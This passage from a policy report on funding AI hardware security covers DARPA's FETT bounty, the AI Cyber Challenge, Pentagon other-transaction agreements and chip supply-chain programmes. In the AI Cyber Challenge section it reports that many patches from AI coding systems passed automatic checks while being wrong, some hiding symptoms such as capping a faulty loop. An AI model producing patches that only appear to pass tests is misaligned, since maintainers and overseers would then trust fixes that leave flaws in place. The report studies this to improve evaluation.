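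The bounty was useful for finding flaws. The teams fixed four of the ten flaws before the bounty ended, and the hackers confirmed that the fixes worked. In June 2021, DARPA released the test platform as open-source software, along with the ordinary processor designs that the teams had started from, but not the secure versions (DARPA, 2021).

FETT is much weaker evidence that the processors were secure. DARPA called the result proof of the processors' value, but its announcement gives no estimate of how many flaws the same people would have found in unprotected ones. Thirteen thousand hours is about six and a half years of work for one person. An SL4 attack on RAND's scale involves 100 specialists for a year, about 15 times as much effort, and a year of an SL5 operation would involve more than 150 times as much. The hackers also had no physical access, so they could not probe the chip or measure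 its power use.

Sponsors can estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered if they let two groups search separately and then compare their findings. Suppose one group finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second group found 40% of the flaws the first group found. If it also found about 40% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total, and about six are still undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both groups look in the same easy places, and it doesn't account for flaws that can be found only by methods neither group knows.

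### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA and ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation that advised on the contest, puts the prize pool at $30.5 million. Seven of 42 teams advanced from the semifinal in August 2024, and each received $2 million (DARPA, 2024). That early payment made it less risky for them to spend another year on the project.

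In the final, the systems had to work for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers planted flaws, mostly modelled on past mistakes, in real programs. The systems could try huge numbers of varied inputs until one crashed the program, a method called fuzzing, or have a language model check the code for errors. A system scored points by submitting an input that triggered a flaw or a patch that removed it without breaking the program. It could also score by judging whether a reported flaw was real or by matching findings that concerned the same flaw.

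The scoring reflected what a software maintainer would want. A patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two. Late entries earned as little as half the points, and inaccurate ones reduced the team's score. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *SoK* using the organisers' data.

| Team | Final score | Prize in the final | Main setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $4 million | Failed on one group of Java programs |
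| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $3 million | Stopped scoring partway through |
| Theori | 210.7 | $1.5 million | Stopped scoring partway through, and lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | None | Lost 13.5 points for inaccuracy |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | None | Set its language-model budget incorrectly |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | None | Lost most of its patch points to a submission bug |
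| Lacrosse | 9.6 | None | Main computer ran out of memory |

Without the accuracy penalties, Theori would have finished second and won another $1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to reliability. One large program produced about a terabyte of files, which may have filled the disks of both Trail of Bits and Theori. In the researchers' laboratory tests of widely used techniques, fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and a simple patching tool correctly fixed 31. They concluded that a system applying such methods reliably would have finished in the top three. The contest therefore rewarded sound engineering at least as much as new research, which is reasonable if the sponsor wants a usable tool.

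Several of these researchers were on the winning team, and some worked for other finalists or the organiser. ARPA-H helped pay for the study. The researchers had unusually good access to the data, but they were not neutral.

### What DARPA got for the money

The teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, the rates were 37% and 25%. (DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it.) The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, with 11 patched, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched.

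DARPA says the systems cost an average of about $152 per task, and compares this with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a task could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a report or a set of matched findings, so dealing with one flaw could count as several tasks. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* bases this average on the $359,000 that the seven teams together spent on computing and language models during the final, which excludes the prizes and two years of development. Dividing the $30.5 million prize pool by the 79 planted and real flaws found in the final gives about $386,000 per flaw. This overstates the cost per flaw, because the prizes also paid for systems that could go on finding flaws.

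Even a contest with an automatic test needs human judges. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to a general coding agent and to the simple patching tool, both using language models available in 2025. Experts examined the patches that passed every automatic check and found that 38% of the agent's and 46% of the tool's were wrong. Some hid the symptom, for example by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run instead of fixing the loop. The top two teams did better, but 16% and 21% of their patches were still wrong. A chip contest would be even more likely to reward a defence that only appeared to work, because hardware is harder to inspect.

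### What happened to the tools

DARPA had the seven finalists release their systems as open-source software, but more than six months after the final, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. The systems relied on a cloud service that the organisers had shut down after the contest. The winner's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines. Each team had also built its own version of the same basic infrastructure, and nobody could easily combine one team's flaw-finder with another's patching tool.

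Chin and colleagues, mostly from the winning team's university, built a common platform that runs on a single machine and moved Atlantis onto it. They then found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity, in eight open-source projects. OpenSSF now hosts this platform and Fuzzing Brain's system, which it says has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. OpenSSF's podcast *AIxCC Part 4* (2026) describes bugs that contest tools found in the Linux kernel and the printing system CUPS.

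This is a better record of public use than most of DARPA's chip security programmes have, but DARPA and ARPA-H had to add $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated their tools into important software. Making ease of use part of the original test might have been cheaper. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate category for systems that small teams could afford to run. For a hardware contest, a similar rule might require an enclosure to fit a standard server rack and let a technician replace a failed unit.

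The tools also face competition from newer AI models. Zhang and colleagues note that by early 2026, models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were already very good at finding and repairing bugs. They expect the contest's methods to remain useful alongside such models, but future systems could be much simpler. A software prize that takes two years to award may pay for work that a general-purpose model can do by the time the contest ends.

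### The cost of checking reports

AI has also made ordinary bug bounties harder to run. Chin and colleagues report that the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its bounty after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers with unconfirmed findings. If checking a report takes two hours and one in 20 is valid, reviewers spend 40 hours for each real flaw they confirm, whatever the size of the reward.

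The AI Cyber Challenge reduced this problem by giving points for inputs that triggered a flaw, which a computer could check. The sponsor of a hardware bounty could require equally clear proof by storing a random number inside each sealed device and paying anyone who can say what it is. A correct answer would show that the researcher had got past the protection. Other attacks, such as changing what the device does, would need a different test.

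### Why chips are harder

Contest organisers can copy software for every entrant at almost no cost, run it thousands of times and start again after a failure. A test of a tamper-responsive enclosure may destroy the enclosure and the accelerator inside. If each attack destroys a $40,000 sample, trying 50 attacks on each of five entries will require $10 million in samples alone.

Emulation avoids much of this expense. FETT's approach would suit a root of trust or the guarantee processor in a flexHEG design, because both are far simpler than a full accelerator. But an emulated processor differs from the finished chip in its heat, power draw and radio emissions, so researchers can't use it to test whether the chip leaks secrets through them. They also can't use it to test the enclosure.

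Open contests also make secrecy harder to manage. They attract people the government has never heard of, but the government can't give them its best attack methods. A successful entrant may also discover how to break an accelerator that data centres already use. Software maintainers can often release a patch within days, but a flaw in silicon may last until the owner replaces the chip. The organiser would therefore need to agree with the manufacturer in advance on how long findings stay private.

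Judges find it hardest to tell whether any flaws remain. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted 63 flaws, so they could calculate what share of them each team found. The same method would work for a contest in detecting hardware Trojans, if the organisers made chips with and without hidden circuits. It would not work for a prize for "the most secure accelerator", because nobody has a complete list of the ways to attack one.

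Hardware contests would probably work best for measurable problems or small parts of a larger system, such as cooling a sealed chip, finding planted Trojans or breaking an emulated security processor. A sponsor could then use the defence law to give the winner a contract for a physical prototype. An advance market commitment, a promise to buy a finished product, could reward larger investments, but the company would still have to pay for development first.

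### The AI Grand Challenges bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3809, would require the National Science Foundation to set up an AI prize programme within a year of the bill becoming law. Senators Booker, Rounds and Heinrich introduced it on 9 February 2026. By the middle of the year it had gone no further than the Senate commerce committee, according to LegiList's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), which also lists an identical House bill, H.R. 7434. The American Institute of Physics's tracker, *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after the bill's introduction.

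The bill names 16 possible subjects, including cybersecurity, national security and supply chain resilience, so a contest on AI hardware security could qualify. However, the only contest it requires is on cancer, with at least $10 million for each winner. Winners of other contests would receive at least $1 million. The bill provides no funding, but it would let the foundation accept money from other agencies, companies and non-profits.

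It would require the foundation to publish a precise goal, measures of success and a method of checking results before each contest. Those rules would make security easier to judge. The minimum prize of $1 million would do little for chips, since even a team certain to win it would lose money on a $2 million enclosure.

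## What are other transactions, and do they deliver?

An other transaction (OT) lets an American agency and a developer negotiate almost every term of their agreement. The Pentagon committed more than $18 billion through OTs in fiscal year 2024, ten times as much as in 2016. Officials say OTs often save a few months and bring in companies that avoid ordinary defence contracts. But the Pentagon doesn't know how many of the prototypes it paid for went into production, and there is little public evidence that its OTs for chips have made those chips more secure.

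### When the Pentagon can use one

Congress first gave the power to use other transactions to NASA in 1958, in the rush to catch up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*. Congress extended the power to defence research three decades later, and then to prototypes and production.

Section 4021 of title 10 of the U.S. Code covers other transactions for basic, applied and advanced research. The Pentagon treats these as financial assistance, so they work much like grants with negotiable terms. Section 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, covers prototypes, which can be physical devices, proofs of concept, new uses of commercial technology or business processes.

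The prototype must be directly relevant to the work of defence staff or to equipment that the department uses or plans to acquire. A sealed accelerator for the Pentagon's own AI servers would qualify, but one meant only for commercial data centres probably would not.

The project also has to meet one of four conditions:

- a nontraditional defence contractor or non-profit research institution takes a significant part in it
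- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost
- a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify an OT

A contractor is nontraditional if it has not worked in the past year on a defence contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. Large companies can qualify. Microsoft and AstraZeneca both do, and a leading chipmaker could too. A traditional contractor can meet the condition for nontraditional participation by hiring a nontraditional specialist firm as a subcontractor. If the traditional contractor worked alone, private money would normally have to cover a third of the cost, or $10 million for a $30 million enclosure.

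Petrie and Aarne's highest estimate for a working flexHEG system was $100 million. That is also the most the Pentagon can spend on one prototype OT before the head of the contracting organisation must determine in writing that the OT is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the determination must concern critical national security objectives, and Congress must get 30 days' notice. The defence act for 2026 did not change these limits. Its only change to section 4022 was to the spelling of "Under Secretary", according to PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, an annotated copy of the law from September 2026.

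### What an agreement can leave out

An OT is a binding contract that is exempt from most procurement law but still subject to general laws on trade secrets, public records and government spending. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's list of exemptions and on GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit of how the Pentagon uses OTs.

| Subject | Standard contract | Prototype OT |
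|---|---|---|
| Competition | Federal competition law applies | Competition "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Evidence about costs | Many contractors must supply cost data and follow federal accounting standards | Whatever the two sides agree |
| Inventions | The government keeps certain rights | Negotiable |
| Ending the agreement | The government can end it alone, and the contractor generally cannot | Some agreements let either side withdraw |
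| Protests by losing bidders | GAO must decide within 100 days | GAO considers only whether the agency was entitled to use an OT |

A losing bidder may still be able to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes a 2024 decision in which the Court of Federal Claims accepted a case because the other transaction was expected to lead to a production contract.

A chipmaker may refuse public money if the terms on inventions let the government claim rights in a design the company sells to everyone. With an OT, the company can keep those rights or trade some of them for a larger payment.

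Officials can also devise new payment terms for an OT. Under a $100 million OT reported in September 2026, the Pentagon pays vendors only for the costs they eliminate (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model*). Under an OT for a tamper-responsive enclosure, the government could similarly pay the vendor each time the enclosure survived an attack by an independent team.

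GAO can examine the records for most prototype OTs worth more than $5 million, but not the records of a company that, in the past year, has made no other agreement allowing a government audit. The newcomers that OTs are supposed to attract are therefore the hardest to audit.

### From a prototype to an order

If the Pentagon awarded a prototype OT competitively and the prototype succeeded, it can order the finished product from the same developer without a second competition. It can use either another OT, called a production OT, or a standard contract.

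An official first has to declare in writing that the prototype succeeded. MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*, a guide from a non-profit that advises the government, lists three possible grounds: the prototype met the project's key technical goals, satisfied the measures of success in the agreement, or produced an unexpectedly good result that justifies production. With security hardware, a badly chosen measure could leave some attacks untested. If the agreement defined success as erasing the keys when a drill touched the enclosure, the Pentagon could order thousands of enclosures that nobody had tested against chemicals or X-rays.

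The law permits a follow-on order even if the original call for proposals didn't mention one. But a defence procurement rule, *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts*, requires documents showing that both the call and the agreement provided for a production contract. An agency that hopes to buy the result should therefore write that option into both from the start.

By the time production begins, the losing teams may have moved on to other work, so the winner can ask for a high price. Suppose two companies develop enclosures and the Pentagon wants 2,000 of the better one. If the winner adds $5,000 to the price of each enclosure, the Pentagon pays an extra $10 million, as much as Petrie and Aarne's lowest budget for developing a whole flexHEG system. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by agreeing on a maximum production price while both companies are still competing.

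The 2026 defence act widened a similar shortcut for commercial products. In a commercial solutions opening, an agency describes a problem and companies propose products or services that might solve it. According to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026), the winner of an openly competed opening can receive the production work without another competition, and the award can be an OT.

### How a consortium passes the money on

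From 2021 to 2024, half of the Pentagon's money for prototype OTs went through consortia. A consortium is a group of companies, universities and non-profits with an interest in one field, such as missiles or electronics. The Pentagon makes an agreement with the group's manager, usually a non-profit organisation. When an agency needs a prototype, the manager sends the request to the members, who reply with short papers or full proposals. After the government chooses a winner, the manager passes the money on as the work proceeds.

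The government pays the manager a fee for this service. A 3% fee, for example, would add $120,000 to a $4 million enclosure project. That could be good value if the agency would otherwise have to find and assess dozens of chip companies itself, but poor value if it already knew which three firms could do the work.

The manager may also receive money before the members need it and earn interest on it in the meantime. At 4% a year, $100 million held for three months would earn $1 million. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman's Mark*, a draft of next year's defence act, would set rules for how managers can use this interest.

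Only members can compete for a consortium's projects, which some analysts see as a limit on competition. Others reply that more companies hear about each project than would otherwise. The four consortia that GAO examined each had 629 to 1,262 members, at least 80% of them nontraditional contractors. These contractors led about 50% to 60% of the projects awarded from 2021 to 2023.

Consortia have also made the money harder to follow, because the federal database has often listed the consortium's manager instead of the company doing the work. It shows $15.5 billion going to one manager, Advanced Technology International, which passed most of it on, over four years. The government added fields for the members' names in 2022, and officials filled them in correctly in 84% of the consortium records from 2023 and 2024 that GAO checked.

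### Where $63 billion went

GAO added up the Pentagon's obligations, meaning the money it had legally committed, and adjusted them for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Prototypes through consortia | Other prototypes | Production OTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $8.1 billion | $7.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 2022 | $6.0 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2023 | $7.1 billion | $6.9 billion | $2.2 billion |
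| 2024 | $7.0 billion | $9.1 billion | About $2 billion |

The last row does not show that only one prototype in eight succeeds, because production follows a prototype by several years and the table leaves out every prototype that moved to a standard production contract.

The Pentagon has no reliable count of those contracts. For its 2023 report to Congress, it asked officials across the department to list them by hand. They listed 48, but GAO found that only seven were standard production contracts and most of the others were OTs. The Pentagon attributed some of the errors to a field missing from its request, and restored the field the following year.

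GAO also followed 18 Army and Space Force weapon systems that had started with prototype OTs. Ten had switched, or planned to switch, to standard contracts for further development and then production. Only two planned to use the option to go into production without competition. Two satellite projects planned to keep ordering new prototypes, since each satellite lasts only five years. The other four had no settled path, including a long-range howitzer that the Army had already cancelled because the gun couldn't withstand repeated firing.

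The 18 systems were not a representative sample, but they show why some officials left OTs. The officials wanted to see contractors' costs, and many of the designs needed more testing before anyone could build them in quantity. Some Army officials had meant to use production OTs until their leaders told them the projects were too expensive. One part of the Pentagon had turned down requests for production OTs because it had too few experienced staff to negotiate them.

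Companies can also have trouble moving from an OT to a standard contract. This happened on two Army projects because the nontraditional contractors lacked approved accounting systems. One project lost two to three months, and in the other a large contractor bought the smaller company. A start-up that builds a good enclosure under an OT could face the same problem when the Pentagon wants to buy the enclosure.

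Production OTs have had mixed results. The Army gave Microsoft one worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then reduced the programme after technical problems and delays. By April 2025 it had committed about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition. GAO doesn't attribute these problems to the OT, and Pentagon officials told GAO that a well-written OT can't fix a badly planned purchase.

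GAO recommended that the Pentagon track standard production contracts that result from prototypes and report fully which consortium members do the work. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations, but GAO lists them as open.

Private counts suggest that the rapid growth has stopped. *Other Transactions (OTs)*, by the procurement-data company GovSpend, puts OTs across all federal agencies at $18.3 billion in fiscal 2025, slightly less than the year before. In March 2025 the defence secretary ordered staff to use OTs by default when buying software. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found little response at first, with the Pentagon making or amending only about 2% more OTs from January to June than in the same months of 2024.

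### Are the freedoms worth it?

In *The Pentagon Has Gone Too Far In Using Other Transaction Authority (OTA)*, Julia Gledhill (2026) argues that the Pentagon now uses OTs to advance major weapon programmes without proper competition or information about costs, and that Congress should narrow the power. The article's subtitle exaggerates in calling OTs the "predominant approach to military contracting". The Pentagon was already spending more than $300 billion a year on goods, services and research in 2019, so $18 billion would have been about 6% of the total.

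Her concern about competition has better support. Davis and Faturechi (2026), in *The Pentagon awarded $350M to a firm tied to a senior DOD official*, describe a $281 million consulting deal that the Pentagon set up as an OT without competitive bidding. Its size and form shocked contracting experts. People who defend OTs usually have experimental technology in mind, not consulting, but the law defines a prototype broadly. As one safeguard, the law bars a developer chosen without competition from using the shortcut to a production order.

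An official who had negotiated a production OT told GAO that the government would probably have got a better deal on price under a standard contract, because the company would have had to reveal more about its costs. That is one person's opinion, but without cost data, outsiders can't check whether other deals were better.

Critics also doubt that the money reaches newcomers. About 94% of OT obligations from 2021 to 2024 went to agreements with significant nontraditional participation, but the Pentagon can't say how much of that money the nontraditional companies received. The main contractors on most of the 18 weapon systems GAO examined were traditional firms such as Raytheon and Lockheed Martin. A change in the 2026 defence act may let companies with billions of dollars in Pentagon contracts keep their nontraditional status, according to *How Billion-Dollar Companies May Benefit From One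 Defense Bill Provision* (2026).

Defenders of OTs reply that the standard rules keep good companies away. Anita Antenucci said in the same article that OTs get real money to companies quickly and that investors are more willing to back a start-up if it can sell without years of paperwork. Her investment bank's defence holdings give her a financial interest in that view, but officials at the Space Development Agency also told GAO that OTs had helped the agency attract and keep companies that would not otherwise have worked with it.

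The evidence suggests that OTs are faster than standard contracts, but it is weak because GAO relied on officials' estimates and did not compare similar projects under the two systems. One official estimated that getting proposals took one to two months for an OT and three to six for a standard contract. Several Army officials said internal approval was at least two months faster for OTs. However, awarding OTs for the 18 weapon systems took anywhere from about one month to 16. The Pentagon's guide calls it a myth that OTs are always quicker, because negotiating every term can take longer than accepting standard ones.

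For hardware security, the case for other transactions is strongest at the prototype stage. The developer and the government may both be unsure what an enclosure can withstand, so it helps to be able to change the goals after each round of attacks. Once the design is settled and the Pentagon wants thousands of enclosures, flexible terms are less useful and not knowing the cost becomes a bigger problem.

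### Other transactions for chips

The Pentagon's Trusted and Assured Microelectronics programme tries to let weapon designers use advanced commercial chips without blindly trusting the manufacturer. The Pentagon's older Trusted Foundry programme relied on approved suppliers, but the best factories mainly serve commercial customers and have little reason to run a whole plant under military rules. Under an approach the Pentagon calls "quantifiable assurance", the newer programme collects evidence at each stage of design and manufacture so that a buyer can estimate the risk that someone has copied or altered a chip.

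RAMP (Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes) applies the idea to physical design, the step that turns a description of a circuit into the layout file a foundry needs. Designers use commercial tools in a protected cloud, where the operator can control access and record changes. In October 2020 the Pentagon announced OTs worth $24.5 million to Microsoft and IBM for the first phase. Microsoft then led a second phase with chip designers, software suppliers and defence contractors. Alongside the first RAMP awards, the Pentagon announced $172.7 million for Intel and Qorvo to give defence projects access to advanced chip packaging in the United States.

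These agreements went through a consortium managed by the National Security Technology Accelerator. GAO lists the Accelerator as the second-largest recipient of the Pentagon's OT money, with $5.2 billion over four years, though it too passes money on to members.

A record of design changes could help catch an insider who altered a layout, and tight access controls make the file harder to steal. Neither measure would reveal a change made later at the foundry, so the buyer would still need to inspect finished chips, as DARPA tried to do in TRUST. They would also miss a Trojan that a supplier had hidden inside a standard cell, unless somebody also checked the cell library. An AI chip company could use the same methods, but it probably already has secure design systems. Start-ups and universities that can't afford such systems would benefit most.

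There is no clear public record of how many chips designed with RAMP have entered weapons, or of a test in which attackers tried to get an altered design past its controls. Without such a test, it is hard to know whether "quantifiable assurance" measures the risk of tampering or mainly how much paperwork a supplier has completed.

The Microelectronics Commons is a much larger effort. The CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, provided it with $2 billion over five years to help researchers turn laboratory designs into prototypes that American factories can make. The Pentagon named eight regional hubs in September 2023. LexLeader's *DoD Funds 8 New Microelectronics Commons Hubs* (2026) puts their total funding at $238 million, an average of about $30 million each. A year after naming the hubs, the Pentagon announced about $269 million more for over 30 projects.

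AI hardware is one of the Commons' six fields, and secure computing for devices outside data centres is another. However, work on AI hardware is often meant to make chips faster or more efficient, which doesn't protect model weights. The Commons is more useful against supply-chain risks. If a university can only get its prototype made abroad, it must send the full design there, where someone could copy or change it. Using a domestic factory removes some of that risk, but a dishonest employee could still copy or change the design.

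The hubs could also suit research on tamper-responsive enclosures, because few university laboratories have the equipment to package a large chip and test it at full power. There is no clear public sign that any hub is building one for a data-centre accelerator.

Independent evidence on the Commons may come soon. On 16 January 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General announced an audit of how well the department manages the programme (*Audit of the DoD's Management of Its National Network for Microelectronics Research*), but it has not yet publicly reported any findings. Even a favourable result would not show that the prototypes resist tampering.

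### Civilian agencies and the Energy Department

Several civilian agencies hold similar powers. GovSpend lists the departments of Homeland Security, Energy, and Health and Human Services as users of OTs, and says the first OT in the federal database was a Homeland Security award to United Airlines. The Commerce Department also has OT power, which the Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* mentions in connection with government support for Intel.

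The Energy Department can use OTs for its research, development and demonstration work, so a project doesn't need a military use. In 2023 the department chose eight companies to share $46 million for designing fusion power plants. Under the OTs, it pays each company only after the company reaches an agreed milestone. The department has also used OTs without providing any money. Under a 2025 pilot scheme for new nuclear reactors, companies pay for their own test reactors, and the OT sets the terms on which the department oversees and authorises the reactors.

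The fusion agreements would be a reasonable model for AI hardware. A chipmaker could receive one payment for an enclosure that keeps a working accelerator cool, another when the enclosure detects known attacks, and the largest when it survives attacks the company has not seen in advance. The Energy Department's national laboratories could carry out those attacks.

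## Can government purchases and factory subsidies secure the chip supply chain?

Government purchases and factory subsidies can keep chips available, but they don't provide evidence that a chip is free of tampering unless the contract also pays for it. The Pentagon spent years buying sensitive chips from approved American suppliers, then lost access to the most advanced ones in 2018 when its only source stopped developing them. It now wants evidence from ordinary commercial plants as well. Two recent American awards, $3.2 billion to Intel and $500 million to SandboxAQ, pay for production and new materials, with no announced share for chip security research.

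### Chips made at home and chips that are sound

A government may fear that a war or trade dispute will cut off its supply of chips, or that someone has hidden a circuit in the chips it receives. People call both problems "supply-chain security", but a new domestic factory mainly solves the first. A dishonest engineer can alter a chip in Arizona as well as in Taiwan, and the designer may have bought a compromised circuit block before the factory received the file. A buyer could also inspect a foreign chip, find nothing wrong, and still be unable to buy another the following year.

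| Measure | Does it keep chips available? | Does it show that they are sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for a domestic factory | Yes, for the types of chip the factory makes | No, though the government can more easily vet staff and inspect the site |
| Approved supplier | Only while the supplier keeps making the chips the buyer needs | Partly, through checks on people and procedures |
| Evidence and tests from an ordinary commercial plant | Only while the plant is willing to sell | Partly, because a test can miss a small change |

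### The Trusted Foundry programme

America's National Security Agency once ran its own chip plant. In 2004 it turned to outside suppliers instead of paying to modernise the plant, according to the National Academies' workshop record, *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016). With the Pentagon, it set up the Trusted Foundry programme and hired IBM to make sensitive chips.

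The programme's inspectors assess suppliers more than they assess chips. GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015) explains that they review the people and processes involved in designing, making and distributing a chip, and that a supplier needs security clearances for its staff and buildings. These checks make it harder for a spy to get a job at the plant, but they won't reveal a change that a cleared employee makes to a chip.

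The programme soon grew to include companies that design, package and test chips. According to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025), these companies could bid for work that required an approved supplier, but they were not guaranteed orders. There were 64 approved suppliers in August 2014 and, according to a conference presentation published by the defence industry association NDIA (2023), 83 in September 2023.

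Although the list of approved suppliers was long, in 2014 IBM was the only one with leading-edge technology that met the Pentagon's needs. That October IBM announced that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, an American company whose main investor belonged to the government of the United Arab Emirates. The committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States approved the deal, and the companies completed it in July 2015.

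The Defense Science Board had warned the Pentagon about the problem in 2005, and GAO criticised officials for failing to prepare an alternative. At a U.S. House hearing after the sale, the opening remarks included a complaint that the department had produced a strategy only in 2009, after Congress required one.

The sale transferred the contract, but the supply continued until 2018, when GlobalFoundries stopped developing its next generation of chips. Chipmakers label generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and the company decided to offer nothing below 12. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis In DoD's Trusted Foundry Program?*, no other American plant then offered secure production of more advanced chips.

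A bigger defence order would probably not have changed the company's mind. GAO notes that an advanced plant can cost several billion dollars a year and needs huge sales, while the Pentagon buys small numbers of unusual chips. Military demand set the pace of innovation in the industry's earlier decades. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) explains that leading chip companies today do not seek defence business and sometimes avoid it.

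The Pentagon still gets older types of chip from approved suppliers. In 2023 it gave GlobalFoundries a new ten-year contract, which I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* describes as the third in a row. Leading AI accelerators need newer manufacturing technology than this contract covers, but a separate security chip, such as a server's root of trust, does much simpler work and could be made by a supplier like GlobalFoundries.

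The approval rule also leaves out most of the chips the Pentagon uses. The Pentagon says the rule applies to chips designed, manufactured or adapted for a particular military purpose. A speaker at the 2016 workshop pointed out that most of the electronics in critical military systems are standard commercial parts. An AI accelerator bought from NVIDIA's normal range would be a standard commercial part.

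### Evidence from commercial plants

In May 2020 a senior Pentagon official told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed and that the department would adopt a "zero trust" approach, which assumes that nothing it buys is safe until checked. That approach led to quantifiable assurance, the method behind the Pentagon's chip-design agreements with Microsoft and IBM.

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) sets out three steps. Engineers first analyse the possible attacks on a chip and estimate the risk of each. They then choose countermeasures and justify any risk that remains. Finally, someone checks whether the analysis and the plan are complete and correct.

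For an AI accelerator, the analysis might identify a change to the chip's layout at the foundry as a serious risk. The buyer could respond by requiring a record of who opened the layout file and by comparing a few finished chips with the original design. It would then have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk that an attacker had altered a chip outside the sample.

Much of the evidence would come from data that manufacturers already collect. According to the U.S. Air Force, commercial chip companies monitor each step of design and production to control quality and protect their designs. Reusing this data should cost the manufacturer less than running a separate secure plant. But quality control is designed mainly to catch accidental errors, and an insider who knows the system could make a change that stays within its normal limits. The manufacturer would also supply the evidence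 about its own work.

Independent inspection reduces that weakness, but it is slow. Speakers at the 2016 workshop said a full physical examination requires trained staff, knowledge of the intended design and a sample known to be good. They also reported that some counterfeit tests give false alarms because genuine chips vary.

The Pentagon struggled to put the new method into practice. It missed Congress's January 2021 deadline for setting security standards for its chip purchases. It wanted the NSA to help lead the work by analysing threats, but the agency declined in April 2021 because it couldn't expand its capacity quickly enough. The inspector general also found that the Pentagon's supporting laboratories lacked the capacity for all the requests they received, and that nobody had clear authority to set priorities.

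Pentagon officials did not agree that they were replacing the trusted foundry model with quantifiable assurance. The deputy head of research told the inspector general that he couldn't plan a transition until someone had proved that quantifiable assurance gave enough protection. He also said the report had misrepresented how well trusted foundries worked. The inspector general replied that the report had not assessed the effectiveness of either model, and that the department's own documents had described the change as a replacement.

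The Pentagon has since kept using both trusted suppliers and evidence-based assurance. A 2024 rule requires a senior official's approval before a programme buys from a supplier that lacks trusted status, and a 2025 instruction requires staff to use evidence-based assurance when making decisions about chips. Blessing says the instruction's main aim is to give the department more ways to manage risk, particularly where no trusted supplier is available.

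One contract combines the two approaches. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that IBM has a $576 million, ten-year contract to create an "evidence based trusted enclave" inside a commercial manufacturing plant. If the enclave works, the Pentagon could use a commercial production line without giving up its own security checks.

A different proposal was split manufacturing, which IARPA's TIC programme tried to develop. The Potomac Institute's *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access Study* argues that the great advantage of split manufacturing is that it does not depend on any single supplier, since the trusted finishing plant could work with any advanced foundry.

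### Secure Enclave: a factory for defence chips

In September 2024 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced Secure Enclave, a $3 billion programme to give the armed forces a reliable domestic source of advanced chips. Intel received the first order. Albon (2024), in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*, describes the programme as an effort to improve commercial factories and create a complete production capability for military chips. It is separate from the Microelectronics Commons and, despite its name, does not develop the isolated areas of a processor that confidential computing uses.

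The government has not announced how much of the Secure Enclave money, if any, will pay for security research. Some production spending will still improve factory security, for example by paying for access controls or separate handling of sensitive designs. But those measures may not help anyone design a tamper-responsive accelerator or develop a better way to find hidden circuits.

In August 2025 Intel announced that the United States would invest $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company, using $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave award and $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received. Intel said it would still deliver what it had promised under Secure Enclave.

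The shares give the government no board seat and no special right to information, so any right to inspect production or see security records would have to come from the Secure Enclave agreement or another contract.

The deal addresses one weakness the IBM sale exposed. If Intel ever owns less than 51% of its manufacturing business, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. That might discourage Intel from selling its plants, though it wouldn't stop the company from abandoning its most advanced technology, as GlobalFoundries did. Intel's chief executive calls it the only company that both develops and makes leading-edge processors in the United States, so the Pentagon could end up depending on one company again.

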